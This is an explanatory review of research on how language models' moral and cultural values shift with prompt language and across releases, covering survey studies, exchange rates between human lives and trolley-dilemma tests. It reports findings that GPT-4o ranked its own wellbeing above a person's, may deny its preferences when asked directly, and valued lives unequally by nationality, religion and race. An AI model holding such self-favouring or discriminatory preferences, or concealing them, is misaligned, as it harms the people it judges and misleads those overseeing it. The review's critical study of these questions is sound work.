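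The experiment also doesn't measure how much answers vary when the same prompt is repeated. It has 21,008 responses, one for each combination of model, prompt type, question and language-country pair, so some of the shift may be random variation. The effect of language would then be smaller than it looks, but it would still not be adaptation.

Wedgwood and colleagues also tested three models designed for particular languages: Jais for Arabic, YandexGPT for Russian and Airavata for Hindi. None predicted local answers better than GPT-5.4 or Gemini, and Jais's predictions were on average further from the human answers than its English baseline. The three models are much smaller than GPT-5.4 and Gemini, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on local text.

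*LLMs and Cultural Values* reached a similar result with ten earlier models, 63 survey questions and 11 languages, using translations that native speakers had corrected. Naming a culture in the prompt brought the answers closer to human ones than changing the language did. Doing both worked no better than naming the culture in English. The answers of all ten models stayed closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

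This may be consistent with the Arabic ratings in the forum test. Arabic-speaking respondents in the World Values Survey are more religious and socially traditional than the models' English answers, so the lower scores for abortion and higher scores for religion probably do move toward those respondents' views. Models may move toward a language's speakers on a few subjects that text in the language discusses often and away from them on others, which would leave an average over 101 questions close to zero. This is only a possibility, and when Wedgwood and colleagues discuss individual subjects, they concentrate on the prompts that asked for a prediction.

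Random error doesn't explain the Arabic results well either, because it would not push several models in the same direction. The models may have learned to associate a language with certain opinions without learning how common those opinions are among its speakers. Such associations would look like adaptation in some cases and like a stereotype in others.

Other studies find that models' answers vary too little between languages. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) had models state the morals of stories in several languages. The morals the models gave varied much less between languages than those people gave. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) compared English and Chinese prompts on several cultural dimensions. GPT and DeepSeek each showed significant differences between the two languages on two dimensions, including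 long-term orientation, but most other comparisons showed no significant difference.

The debate study describes this lack of variation as potentially concerning, since the models may be giving everyone the values of a single culture. An auditor who wants consistent moral judgments would see the same result as a success. A model that matched the average opinion of each language's speakers could still serve people badly, because a language is a poor guide to an individual's values. A Hindi speaker who asks about divorce may disagree with most other Hindi speakers, and may be asking for that reason.

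### Advice on personal problems

Giving advice is closer to making a tradeoff than answering a survey is, because advice often has to favour one good over another. Jeripity Venkata (2026) wrote ten personal dilemmas for *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on them. In one, the eldest child of ageing parents has a great job offer abroad. Two other language models scored the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

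The most useful comparison keeps the user's stated country the same and changes only the language. For example, a user says "I am from India" in English in one version and in Hindi in the other. Claude's advice was 0.14 points more collectivist in the local language than in English, while Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4's was 0.09 points more individualist, but this difference was not statistically significant.

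Claude and Gemini could both have been adapting to the speakers' values only if those values lay between the two models' English advice. More likely, at least one model moved away from the speakers' values. The evidence for either shift is weak, however. Claude's result (*p* = 0.017) narrowly misses the threshold of 0.0167 that a standard correction for three comparisons would require, and Gemini's (*p* = 0.034) misses it clearly. The two scoring models also agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.58.

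Jeripity Venkata also compares the models' advice with World Values Survey data and concludes that the models are more individualist than most of the populations. That conclusion is unreliable because the study seems to mislabel the survey questions. It uses question 45 to measure attitudes to divorce, but Vicario and colleagues list divorce as question 185. It also uses question 75 to measure views on women's careers, but Wedgwood and colleagues classify it as a question about trust in institutions.

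Adaptation and error can also occur in the same answer. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (Jain and Chopra, 2026) tested five small and medium-sized models on 20 requests for advice on subjects such as health, business and education. None of the requests mentioned a culture. A judge model rated the answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew lower in quality than those in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese.

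The researchers then translated all the answers into English and had a model guess which culture each one reflected. The model usually picked a culture associated with the original language. A user who writes in Hindi may therefore get advice that is better suited to life in India but lower in quality. However, an answer that mentions Indian schools fits the user's likely location without necessarily reflecting different values.

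Jain and Chopra, unusually, checked whether irrelevant changes to the prompt affected one of their results. They asked one of the models, Qwen3-14B, factual questions about different cultures. Its accuracy varied significantly between languages, but not when they added different random strings to the prompt. Chance is therefore an unlikely cause of the differences in knowledge, but they didn't run this check on the advice.

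Earlier models also tended to favour local options. In *7 Points to Tsinghua but 10 Points to 清华?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to recommend universities, cities to move to and travel destinations. GPT-3.5 gave Tsinghua University in Beijing 7 points out of 10 in English and 10 in Chinese. The Chinese answer also dismissed the university's disadvantages, which looks more like bias than helpful adaptation. A Chinese-speaking student might still have good reasons to prefer Tsinghua, such as the language of teaching.

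### Real conversations

The main evidence from real conversations is Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026. It covers 309,815 conversations in which users gave Claude a subjective task. Anthropic sampled equally from three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and from the 20 most common languages on its website. A model then marked which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, each response expressed.

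Anthropic reduced these labels to four scales, each based on values that tend to appear together. Claude's responses expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigour in English and Russian. They were most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. Anthropic suggests that two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, could form different impressions of its quality.

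Users of different languages also ask for different things. Anthropic adjusted for the task, the topic and the values users expressed, but such adjustments can miss differences in tone or purpose. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* notes that the four scales account for only about 15% of the variation that remained after the adjustments, and that Sonnet 4.6, one of the models in the study, assigned the labels. Anthropic checked for language bias with 800 translated conversations but could not rule it out. Sonnet 4.6 might, for example, count an ordinary polite phrase in Hindi as warmth.

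The study doesn't compare Claude's responses with the values or preferences of the people who speak each language, so it can't show whether the differences are adaptations or errors. Anthropic says it doesn't know what causes the differences or how much variation is desirable. Warmth and rigour also describe how Claude treats the user more than what it recommends, so a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker could get the same advice in a different tone.

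Real conversations with a clear conflict of values are hard to find. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) examined 10,000 opening requests in English from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Only 92 asked for advice, and 23 of those involved a conflict between values. The true number is higher, because this count leaves out conflicts that came up later or during other tasks. But if the same rate held in other languages, researchers who wanted 200 such requests in each of 20 languages would have to search about 1.7 million conversations.

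## Exchange rates between human lives, and what happened when they were measured again

Unlike survey ratings, exchange rates measure the size of a tradeoff. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) estimated these rates for human lives and found large differences between nationalities. According to one later summary, GPT-4o's rate was roughly 20 American lives to one Nigerian life. In October 2025, Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* applied a similar method to newer models. It also found very large rates, but the rankings differed between models, and part of the pattern depended on the names used for each group in the prompt.

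### From choices to utilities

The method starts by making the model choose between two outcomes, labelled A and B. The prompt presents them as observations about the state of the world, and the model must answer with only the letter of the state it would prefer. In the experiment on nationality, each outcome is that some number of people from one country are saved from a terminal illness. Mazeika has explained that this wording avoids refusals.

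The model answers each question 20 times, ten with the options in each order. Asking about every possible pair would take too many queries, so a program picks pairs that look nearly tied or involve outcomes it has rarely compared. The main experiment had 500 outcomes of many kinds, and the program used 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs.

The next step turns the answers into utilities, numbers that show how highly the model ranks each outcome. Mazeika and colleagues use a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It gives each outcome a mean utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model picks outcome *x* over outcome *y* is:

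P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

The function Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability, which is 50% if the two means are equal and 84% if they differ by as much as the combined noise in the denominator. A program adjusts the means and variances until the predicted probabilities come as close as possible to the model's answers.

In the version of the paper for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o's fitted utilities predicted its preferred option in 92.0% of pairs that the fit had not used. The same procedure reached only 50.3% on a simulated model that answered at random. But many of the comparisons are easy, because the 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid strike, so the 92.0% doesn't show how precisely the method measures a small difference in how a model values people of two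 nationalities.

### From utilities to an exchange rate

For each group, Mazeika and colleagues fit a curve to the utilities of different numbers of lives:

U(*N*) = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*

Here *N* is the number of people saved, and *b* is the utility of saving one. The slope *a* determines how much utility rises as *N* grows. Because the curve is logarithmic, going from 1 life to 2 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 200.

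The exchange rate comes from finding the numbers at which two curves have the same height. Suppose *N*₁ lives from group 1 are worth as much as *N*₂ lives from group 2. If both curves have the same slope, then:

*N*₂ / *N*₁ = e^((*b*₁ − *b*₂) / *a*)

If the slopes differ, the exchange rate changes with the number of lives. For example, if group 1 has a slope of 0.6, group 2 has a slope of 0.5, and *b*₁ − *b*₂ is 1.15, then one life from group 1 is worth 10 from group 2, but 100 lives from group 1 are worth about 2,500, or 25 each. Mazeika and colleagues combine comparisons in both directions into one figure per pair of groups, which hides any such change.

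They also leave out any group whose curve fits badly, with a mean squared error above 0.05. A curve just inside that limit typically differs from the estimated utilities by about 0.22, which at a slope of 0.5 corresponds to a factor of 1.6 in the number of lives. Many curves fit much better, including GPT-4o's curves for the wellbeing of particular individuals.

A critic who reran the published code found another source of error. The first fit sometimes ranked receiving $600,000 above $800,000, although the models rank such pairs correctly when asked directly. The critic suggested fitting the logarithmic curves straight to the models' choices, which would require far fewer estimates. Mazeika replied that the curves fit very well and that little accuracy is lost.

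### What GPT-4o's choices implied

GPT-4o valued lives from Nigeria most, followed by Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Mazeika and colleagues state one rate in words, about 10 American lives for 1 Japanese life. The rate of 20 American lives for 1 Nigerian life comes from the later summary. Together, the two rates imply that GPT-4o valued one Nigerian life about as much as two Japanese lives.

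GPT-4o also traded roughly 10 Christian lives for one atheist life. In a test that used years of healthy life instead of rescues, it ranked its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's, and another AI system's wellbeing above Vladimir Putin's. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

They describe the rates as morally concerning biases. The countries are ordered roughly from poorer to richer, which suggests at least one other reading. A model would produce this order if it favoured people in poorer countries, or if it treated the options as news and judged the rescue of dying patients to be more remarkable where good hospitals are scarce. The rates alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

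### How a small change in choices halves the rate

Exchange rates are very sensitive because the formula contains an exponential. The table assumes equal slopes of 0.5 and a combined noise of 1. The middle column shows how often the model would save the favoured group when both groups are the same size.

| Difference *b*₁ − *b*₂ | Preference share for the favoured group | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
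| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 0.35 | 64% | 2 |
| 1.15 | 87% | 10 |
| 1.5 | 93% | 20 |
| 2.3 | 99% | 100 |

Going from 93% to 87% halves the rate from 20 to 10. With 20 answers per pair, that is a difference of about one answer. The real estimates are steadier than this because they draw on many pairs, so chance errors partly cancel out. But a new wording or snapshot could move all the pairs in the same direction, and that shift would not cancel out.

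The exchange rate depends just as much on the slope. With the difference fixed at 1.5, raising the slope from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the rate from 20 to 12, and reducing it to 0.4 raises the rate to 43. Two models can therefore favour one group equally often when the numbers of lives are equal and still have very different exchange rates, because one responds more strongly to the number of lives. A rate near 1 may mean that a model hardly distinguishes between the groups, or that its response to the numbers outweighs the distinction.

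The same change between two releases can look minor as a preference share (a drop from 93% to 87%) and dramatic as an exchange rate (a drop from 20 lives to 10). Readers can judge such a change only if the study reports the choices and the slopes along with the rate.

### The repeat on newer models

Arctotherium tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, three sizes of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4 Fast, Kimi K2, and DeepSeek V3.1 and V3.2. The groups differed in race, gender, immigration status and religion. Some of the rates are below. ICE is the US agency that enforces immigration law.

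| Model | More valued group | Less valued group | Lives of the second group equal to one of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | South Asian people | white people | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Black people | white people | 8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | South Asian people | white people | 17 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Black people | white people | 12.5 |
| GPT-5 | non-white groups | white people | 20 |
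| GPT-5 Mini | women | men | 4.35 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | women | men | about 1.5 |
| GPT-5 | most immigrant groups | native-born Americans | 2–3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | native-born Americans | skilled immigrants | 4.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | undocumented immigrants | ICE agents | about 7,000 |

All the models valued women above men, though Grok 4 Fast came close to treating them equally. Every model except Grok also valued white people much less than other racial groups. DeepSeek V3.1, from a Chinese developer, gave almost the same results on race as GPT-5 and Gemini. This fits an earlier finding by Mazeika and colleagues that the utilities of different models grew more alike as the models became more capable. They suspect overlapping training data are the cause.

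Other rankings did not hold across models. The two Claude models were the most similar to GPT-4o, valuing all the groups in a category noticeably differently. GPT-5, Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi valued most groups about equally and only a few far less than the rest. DeepSeek was the only model to value native-born Americans above immigrants. On religion, Gemini's order was similar to GPT-4o's, with Jewish and Muslim people near the top and Christians at the bottom, but its exchange rates between religious groups were much smaller than those between racial groups. DeepSeek also valued Christians less, but unlike GPT-4o it put atheists among the less valued groups.

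Because the result resembles Elon Musk's views, Arctotherium believes that xAI, Grok's developer, deliberately made the model treat groups equally. This is a guess, and Grok could also have reached rates near 1 by responding strongly to the number of lives. Its slopes would help show whether it did.

The results on race and immigration don't retest the Nigerian–American rate, so they can't show whether OpenAI's newer models changed on nationality. Mazeika and colleagues also list a limitation of their method that affects comparisons between models: the prompt doesn't specify the starting state of the world, so each model may assume a different one. For example, a model that takes a cure for cancer for granted would assign little utility to news of its discovery. A difference between two releases could therefore partly come from a change in what they assume about the world.

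Arctotherium's immigration categories included both "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens", two names for largely the same people, so the results happen to test the effect of wording. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued undocumented immigrants more than any other group, at over 40 times as much as native-born Americans. It put illegal aliens second from the bottom, above only ICE agents. Since it would still save one illegal alien over 100 ICE agents, its rates imply that it valued a life between 40 and 70 times as much when the person was called an undocumented immigrant rather than an illegal alien. For GPT-5, the factor is about 11.

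These factors are as large as most of the rates in the table. One explanation is that the models respond to the attitude each term expresses, since people who say "illegal alien" usually hold different political views from people who say "undocumented immigrant". The rate for a group would then partly reflect the contexts in which its name appears in the training text. Names such as "Nigerian" and "American" are less loaded, so the problem is probably smaller for nationality.

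The rate of 7,000 also shows how far these estimates can go beyond the choices they are based on. With a slope of 0.5 and a noise of 1, it would correspond to a model that picked the ICE agent about once in 200,000 answers when the numbers on both sides were equal. Twenty answers are too few to measure such a small share, so the rate must come from comparisons at very unequal numbers, from chains of comparisons through other groups, or from extending the curve.

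### Does the model read the question as a choice?

Much of the criticism concerns what the question means. Mazeika and colleagues write that GPT-4o is "willing to trade off" American lives for Japanese ones. A trade would require the model to let one group die to save the other, but GPT-4o was only asked which of two observations it prefers, and was not told that the other group would die.

The critic who reran the code found signs that GPT-4o Mini read it in this looser way. Given a choice between saving a Muslim from a terminal illness and receiving $30, the model took the money in 68% of answers when the options were in one order. Its explanation treated the rescue as something that happens elsewhere and the $30 as a benefit to itself. In the other order, it almost always chose to save the life. Averaged over both orders, it chose the life about 66% of the time, which doesn't match its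 answers in either order.

Mazeika tried the same prompt and reports that GPT-4o Mini chose to save the life every time. He also says the money outcomes made little difference in the terminal-illness experiment, because nearly all of them ranked at the bottom. The $30 case is therefore weak evidence against the exchange rates for nationality, but it does show how a model could answer the question without treating it as a tradeoff.

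In a second test, the same critic examined those rates directly, using a prompt that stated both consequences of each option, for example that 600 Christians are saved and 500 Muslims die, or the reverse. This should have changed little if the models had already understood the original question as a tradeoff, but GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini both showed much weaker preferences between religions and between nationalities. The rates still did not fall to 1.

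Mazeika replies that his team tried several phrasings of the terminal-illness question and got very similar results. In the paper's framing check, the utilities also stayed highly correlated, but that check varied only the question, such as "Which option do you prefer?", and not the description of who lives and who dies. The two findings are therefore compatible, since GPT-4o's ranking may be stable when the question changes slightly, while its rates shrink once the prompt spells out the consequences.

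This is the strongest criticism of the headline figures, because the new prompt expresses the tradeoff better than the original. It is a weaker criticism of the ranking. The critic thinks that some groups may well stay in the same order when the framing changes, but that the size of the rates does not stay the same.

### A choice with no neutral answer

The prompt has no option for saying that the two groups matter equally. A person given this prompt might reject the comparison and pick a letter only because the instructions require one.

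Mazeika answers that forced choices are standard in behavioural economics and that the fit treats answers that depend on the order of the options as indifference. For instance, when GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever was listed as option A. It always took the money when the amount was $10,000, and always took the car when it was $1,000. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into a 50% share for each option, which is the right result for an indifferent model. Mazeika and colleagues also found that this averaging made the utilities much better at predicting the models' other choices.

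The reply is convincing about indifference, because a model with no view on nationality would have a rate near 1, not 10. A simple tiebreaker couldn't explain the result either, because a model that always saved more people, and considered nationality only when the numbers were equal, would also have a rate near 1. With the slopes and noise assumed above, a rate of 10 implies that the model picks one person of the favoured nationality over two of the other in 79% of answers.

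However, the averaging produces the same 50% for a model that considers two groups equal and one that would decline to rank them, so Bigman and Gray's objection to trolley-type designs applies here too. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge a related limit: utilities cannot easily represent an absolute moral rule. A model could apply the rule "never choose between patients by nationality" only if it had an option that allowed it to do so.

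### Would the rates hold in use?

Another critic listed what a reader might expect from the claim about American and Japanese lives. GPT-4o might give military advice that sacrificed nearly ten Americans to save one Japanese person, count a Japanese life ten times as heavily when comparing charities, or accept ten times as many workplace deaths among American employees. Researchers could simulate each of these situations and vary only the nationality. The published choices between A and B provide little evidence about how the model would behave in them.

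Mazeika answers that preferences over hypothetical outcomes can be worrying on their own. If someone says they hate people from a certain country, most listeners would be concerned even without proof that the speaker would hurt anyone. The comparison has some force, though such a statement is explicit, while GPT-4o's exchange rates can be inferred only by fitting a statistical model to many of its answers.

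Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether a model's utilities predict its free-text answers. They asked questions such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum, and the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. This shows that the utilities carry over to free-text answers, but the result may not extend to choices between patients, which are very different from choices between paintings.

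The utilities barely changed when the researchers put long software-engineering logs before the questions. Context relevant to the choice has a much larger effect. When a model role-played American politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while its utilities as Sanders and as Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. The exchange rates therefore describe how a model answers by default, without a role or a user's goals to consider.

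Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, found that context had similar effects on how models trade money for hotel room features. They gave models 240 choices between rooms and calculated the price those choices implied for each feature, such as a harbour view. The implied prices for GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3.1 Pro were generally higher than those from a study of real guests. They rose when the prompt described a business traveller or included expensive past bookings, and fell when it described a student or included cheap ones.

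A travel assistant should adapt to a student's budget, so a shift in these amounts is not a fault. But it does mean that a price measured without context is a poor guide to the price in a real conversation. The hotel study doesn't address whether context moves exchange rates between human lives as easily. Several smaller models in the study kept choosing the first room whatever its features, and some results implied a preference for paying more. Reusens and colleagues excluded those models because any amount calculated from such answers would be meaningless.

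Mazeika has also said that exchange rates move much closer to 1 when the models reason before they answer, and he compares this to the difference between quick and deliberate human judgments. A considerable gap could still remain, so one reader's conclusion that the whole effect disappears in reasoning models goes too far. But a model that made real decisions about who receives treatment would probably reason first, in which case the original rates exaggerate the problem. Reasoning could lower the rates by weakening the preference between groups, or by making the models respond more to the number of lives at stake.

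### Exchange rates and the prompt language

Mazeika and colleagues translated their English questions into Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish and asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini to answer them. They report strong correlations between the utilities in all seven languages and conclude that the preferences are robust to translation. They do not give exchange rates for each language.

A model's utilities can correlate highly between two languages even when its exchange rates differ considerably. Suppose the utilities have a standard deviation of 1, and translation typically shifts each one up or down by 0.35. The utilities in the two languages would correlate at about 0.94. But if the shift is the same for every number of people from a given country, the difference between two countries would typically be off by about 0.5. With a slope of 0.5, that multiplies or divides the exchange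 rate by 2.7, so a rate of 20 in English could easily be 7 or 54 in Korean.

The correlations make it unlikely that a model's broad priorities reverse completely between English and Arabic. They are weak evidence about differences between nationalities, because those are small compared with the difference between a rescued child and a new kayak. In *Cash or Comfort?*, switching languages sometimes changed the price of an inconvenience a hundredfold, so a stable ranking doesn't imply a stable exchange rate. Testing this for human lives would require asking the same terminal-illness questions in each language, using several wordings per language to measure how much the answers vary with wording alone, and reporting the slopes and rates separately.

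## Successive releases given the same moral test

The exchange-rate studies tested different models on different groups, so comparing them shows little about how one developer's updates changed a model. The Moral Machine is better for this because researchers have put the same kinds of dilemma to many successive releases. In one of the widest comparisons, bin Ahmad and Takemoto tested 52 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Gemma families, mostly on 10,000 or 50,000 scenarios each. Developers have since replaced these models, which date from 2024 and earlier, but the results are a useful record of how far an update can change a model's moral weightings.

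### Large moves and small ones

Gemini 1.5 Flash reversed its preference between passengers and pedestrians from snapshot 001 to 002, whereas GPT-3.5 lost its preference for sparing people who crossed legally. The AMCE for that preference fell from 0.7 in the March 2023 version to about 0 in later versions, so GPT-3.5 went from sparing the law-abiding side 85% of the time to sparing it about half the time. GPT-4's results on the same test barely changed, although OpenAI was also updating that model over much of the same period.

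GPT-3.5's answers may simply have become more random. If a later version answers as before in a fraction *k* of scenarios and picks at random in the rest, every AMCE shrinks to *k* times its old value. GPT-3.5's preference for humans over pets fell from 0.7 to 0.2, which gives a *k* of about 0.29. Its preference for the law-abiding should then also have fallen to 0.2, but it fell to about 0. More random answers could explain most of both changes, though probably not the whole loss of the preference for the law-abiding. A switch in the favoured label could explain the Gemini reversal, but it would not remove a preference for the law-abiding as easily.

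bin Ahmad and Takemoto also calculated how far each model was from human choices. Among open models, the larger ones tended to be closer. Updates did not reliably bring models closer, but this finding answers a different question from whether the models changed, as the table shows. It compares three of the changes with the human values given earlier.

| Model and preference | AMCE before | AMCE after | Human AMCE | Gap before | Gap after |
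|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, pedestrians over passengers | −0.7 | +0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| GPT-3.5, lawful over unlawful | 0.7 | about 0 | 0.3–0.4 | 0.3–0.4 | 0.3–0.4 |
| GPT-3.5, humans over pets | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

GPT-3.5 went from giving the law twice as much weight as people do to giving it almost none, but its distance from people stayed the same. The Gemini reversal slightly reduced that model's distance from people. Tracking only this distance could miss both changes.

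### Did ChatGPT become more utilitarian?

Newer work looks for a consistent direction of change across releases. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2026), in *Does a smarter ChatGPT become more utilitarian?*, concluded that more capable versions of ChatGPT give "decisively more utilitarian" answers to the trolley and footbridge dilemmas. A utilitarian answer here accepts one death to prevent several. They compared GPT-4o with o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, and sent each dilemma to each model 1,000 times.

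Their very short prompt said that the model knew the trolley problem, asked "Should I pull the lever?" and demanded a yes or no along with the number of people who would die. Johannes Himmelreich repeated the test for *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* with four OpenAI models and three extra wordings. One wording reversed the order of "yes" and "no", another described the scenario in full, and the last asked whether pulling the lever was "morally permissible". The table lists the models by snapshot date, from July 2024 to April 2025, and shows how often each said yes in the three most informative versions of the prompt. Each figure comes from 100 answers.

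| Model | Trolley: original | Trolley: described | Trolley: permissible | Footbridge: original | Footbridge: described | Footbridge: permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 7% | 0% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 100% | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2% | 71% | 53% |
| o3 | 86% | 94% | 97% | 5% | 43% | 9% |

On the trolley problem, GPT-4o looked less utilitarian than the reasoning models only under the original prompt. There, it answered yes in 14% of cases and no in 17%. The rest were refusals or answers that took no clear side. When the prompt described the dilemma, GPT-4o was as likely as any other model to favor pulling the lever.

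Himmelreich attributes the refusals to the phrase "Should I", which asks the model for advice. That cannot be the whole cause, because GPT-4o answered yes every time when the prompt kept the phrase but described the dilemma. The refusals may have come from combining a request for advice with only the dilemma's name. His "permissible" version also changes the question slightly, since an act can be permissible without being something anyone should do. GPT-4o mini's answers about the footbridge fit that distinction. It never endorsed pushing when the prompt described the scenario and asked what the user should do, but it called pushing permissible 92% of the time. However, GPT-4o mini's answers are weak evidence in general, because on the trolley problem it kept answering yes even when Himmelreich swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no".

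Both reasoning models were more willing than GPT-4o to push in every version, so part of the footbridge result holds. But o3 was much less willing than the smaller o3-mini in two of the three versions shown, so willingness did not simply rise with capability. Refusals explain some of this difference. On the described footbridge, o3 refused 30% of the time, and 61% of its remaining answers favoured pushing. In the "permissible" version, however, the reasoning models largely stopped refusing, and o3 still said yes only 9% of the time.

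Answers to the original trolley prompt also vary widely when the model stays the same. Pfeffer and colleagues recorded 41.5% yes answers from GPT-4o. Himmelreich recorded 30% from the same snapshot, and 14% nine days later. A 16-point difference between two releases on this prompt would therefore be no larger than the change Himmelreich recorded without a new release.

Refusals also complicate an older comparison. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim gave GPT models trolley problems and similar dilemmas to study the models' use in legal decisions. GPT-3.5 often refused to decide. GPT-4 gave plainly utilitarian answers, and mostly kept doing so when instructed to decide by duty instead. The two models therefore differ partly in how often they answered, and we can't tell what GPT-3.5 would have chosen in the cases it declined.

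Describing newer models as "more utilitarian" may also be too simple. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) examined the reasons that models gave for forced choices between two groups in trolley dilemmas. More capable models relied more on duties and rules when the groups were the same size, and more on consequences when the sizes differed. This makes sense, because counting lives cannot decide between groups of equal size. Newer models would therefore seem to become more utilitarian on a test with many unequal groups and less utilitarian on one with equal groups.

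### Ratings of wrongdoing and political attitudes

Studies of moral ratings cover more developers, though they measure attitudes rather than tradeoffs. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) had 21 models from six developers rate how wrong various acts were, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). The 116 short scenarios came from an earlier survey of Americans, and most described a violation of a single kind of moral norm. In one loyalty scenario, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year.

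For almost every developer, larger and more capable models were further from the American average. They treated disloyalty and disobedience as less serious, and harm, unfairness and restrictions on liberty as more serious. This need not contradict bin Ahmad and Takemoto, who found that larger open models came closer to people, because the two tests cover different moral judgments. A model could learn to save the larger group, as most people would, and also judge employees who mock their company less harshly than before.

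Kirgis calls the results preliminary. The trend comes partly from a two-dimensional map of the ratings, which leaves out some of the differences between models. Many of the comparisons are also between small and large models, or between models with and without reasoning, rather than between a release and its successor.

His map also shows signs of stability. Models from the same developer tend to sit close together, and the OpenAI models released after GPT-3.5 Turbo form a tight group away from all the others. This resembles the Moral Machine results, in which GPT-3.5 changed a lot and GPT-4 very little. OpenAI's models may have shifted early and changed little since, at least on the attitudes this survey covers.

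In *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues also found mostly stable moral profiles, both within each model and between models. They gave 90 scenarios from the same source to GPT-4, Claude, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3, Mistral and DeepSeek V3, five times each. On average, the models rated unfairness as the most serious wrong (2.86 out of 4) and disloyalty as the least (1.50). If companies in the United States, France and China produce models with such similar priorities, an ordinary update seems unlikely to reverse them.

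The five runs all took place within five hours, though, so they measure how consistently each model answers, not how answers change between releases. They are most useful as a baseline for how much ratings vary without a change of release. Oliver and colleagues give each model a reliability score, where 1 means it rated every scenario the same way each time. Across all scenarios, the scores ranged from 0.51 for Gemini to 0.77 for GPT-4. For loyalty alone, they ranged from 0.05 for Gemini to 0.57 for Claude.

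Loyalty is also where Kirgis found the largest gap between models and people, so small changes in loyalty ratings between releases are especially suspect. His finding still has value despite the low reliability scores, because he averaged over many scenarios and repeated most questions ten times, which cancels much of the noise. Reliability also looks low whenever a model gives nearly all disloyal acts the same mild rating, because even tiny fluctuations then make up most of the variation.

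Kirgis found newer models moving towards the values that American liberals emphasise, but in political surveys newer models can appear less left-leaning. *Evaluating biases in large language models over time* (2026) found this when it compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 across 4,000 answers. Both findings can be true, because a model can condemn cruelty more strongly and still give more balanced answers about taxes. Whether models seem to drift left or right therefore depends on which questions the researchers asked.

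### Three generations of four open models

*The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, July 2026) is the most systematic recent audit of successive releases. It measures truthfulness, social bias and safety rather than moral tradeoffs, but it handles the noise floor better than most studies of moral tradeoffs do. It covers three generations of each of four open model lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma), using 200 questions from each of five benchmarks. Every question appeared in three prompt formats, and a model's score on a benchmark was its average over the formats.

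Four model lines, each scored on five benchmarks across two steps between generations, give 40 changes in score. Ignoring direction, the average change was 8.00 percentage points. For comparison, Fan and colleagues simulated the scores each line would have produced if its true accuracy had never changed. The average simulated change was 2.22 points.

That baseline comes from a rough calculation. A score near 50% on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Averaging three independent formats reduces it to 2.0, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 2.9. The typical size of a random difference is about 0.8 times that, or 2.3 points. The real formats are not independent, and each generation answered the same questions, so the true baseline could be higher or lower. Fan and colleagues therefore call the result a large effect (3.6 times the baseline)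 but do not present it as a formal significance test.

The average hides a big difference between the lines. Averaging the published changes separately gives these figures:

| Line | Average change per step |
|---|---|
| Mistral | 3.7 points |
| Gemma | 8.3 points |
| Yi | 8.6 points |
| Qwen | 11.3 points |

The scores of Mistral's three versions varied only slightly more than they would by chance. On the truthfulness test they were 50.8%, 51.2% and 50.0%, while Qwen's were 42.5%, 51.3% and 24.7%. Almost half of all 40 changes were for the worse, so a newer release was not reliably better.

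Some of these changes may have little to do with truthfulness or bias. One of the three formats asked for an explanation before the final letter, but the researchers cut every response off after 64 tokens, or about 50 words. A newer model that writes longer explanations could be cut off before it answers. The scoring program would then take whichever option letter came last, so a change in style could look like a change in values. This could not explain all of Qwen's fall, because the other two formats did not ask for an explanation.

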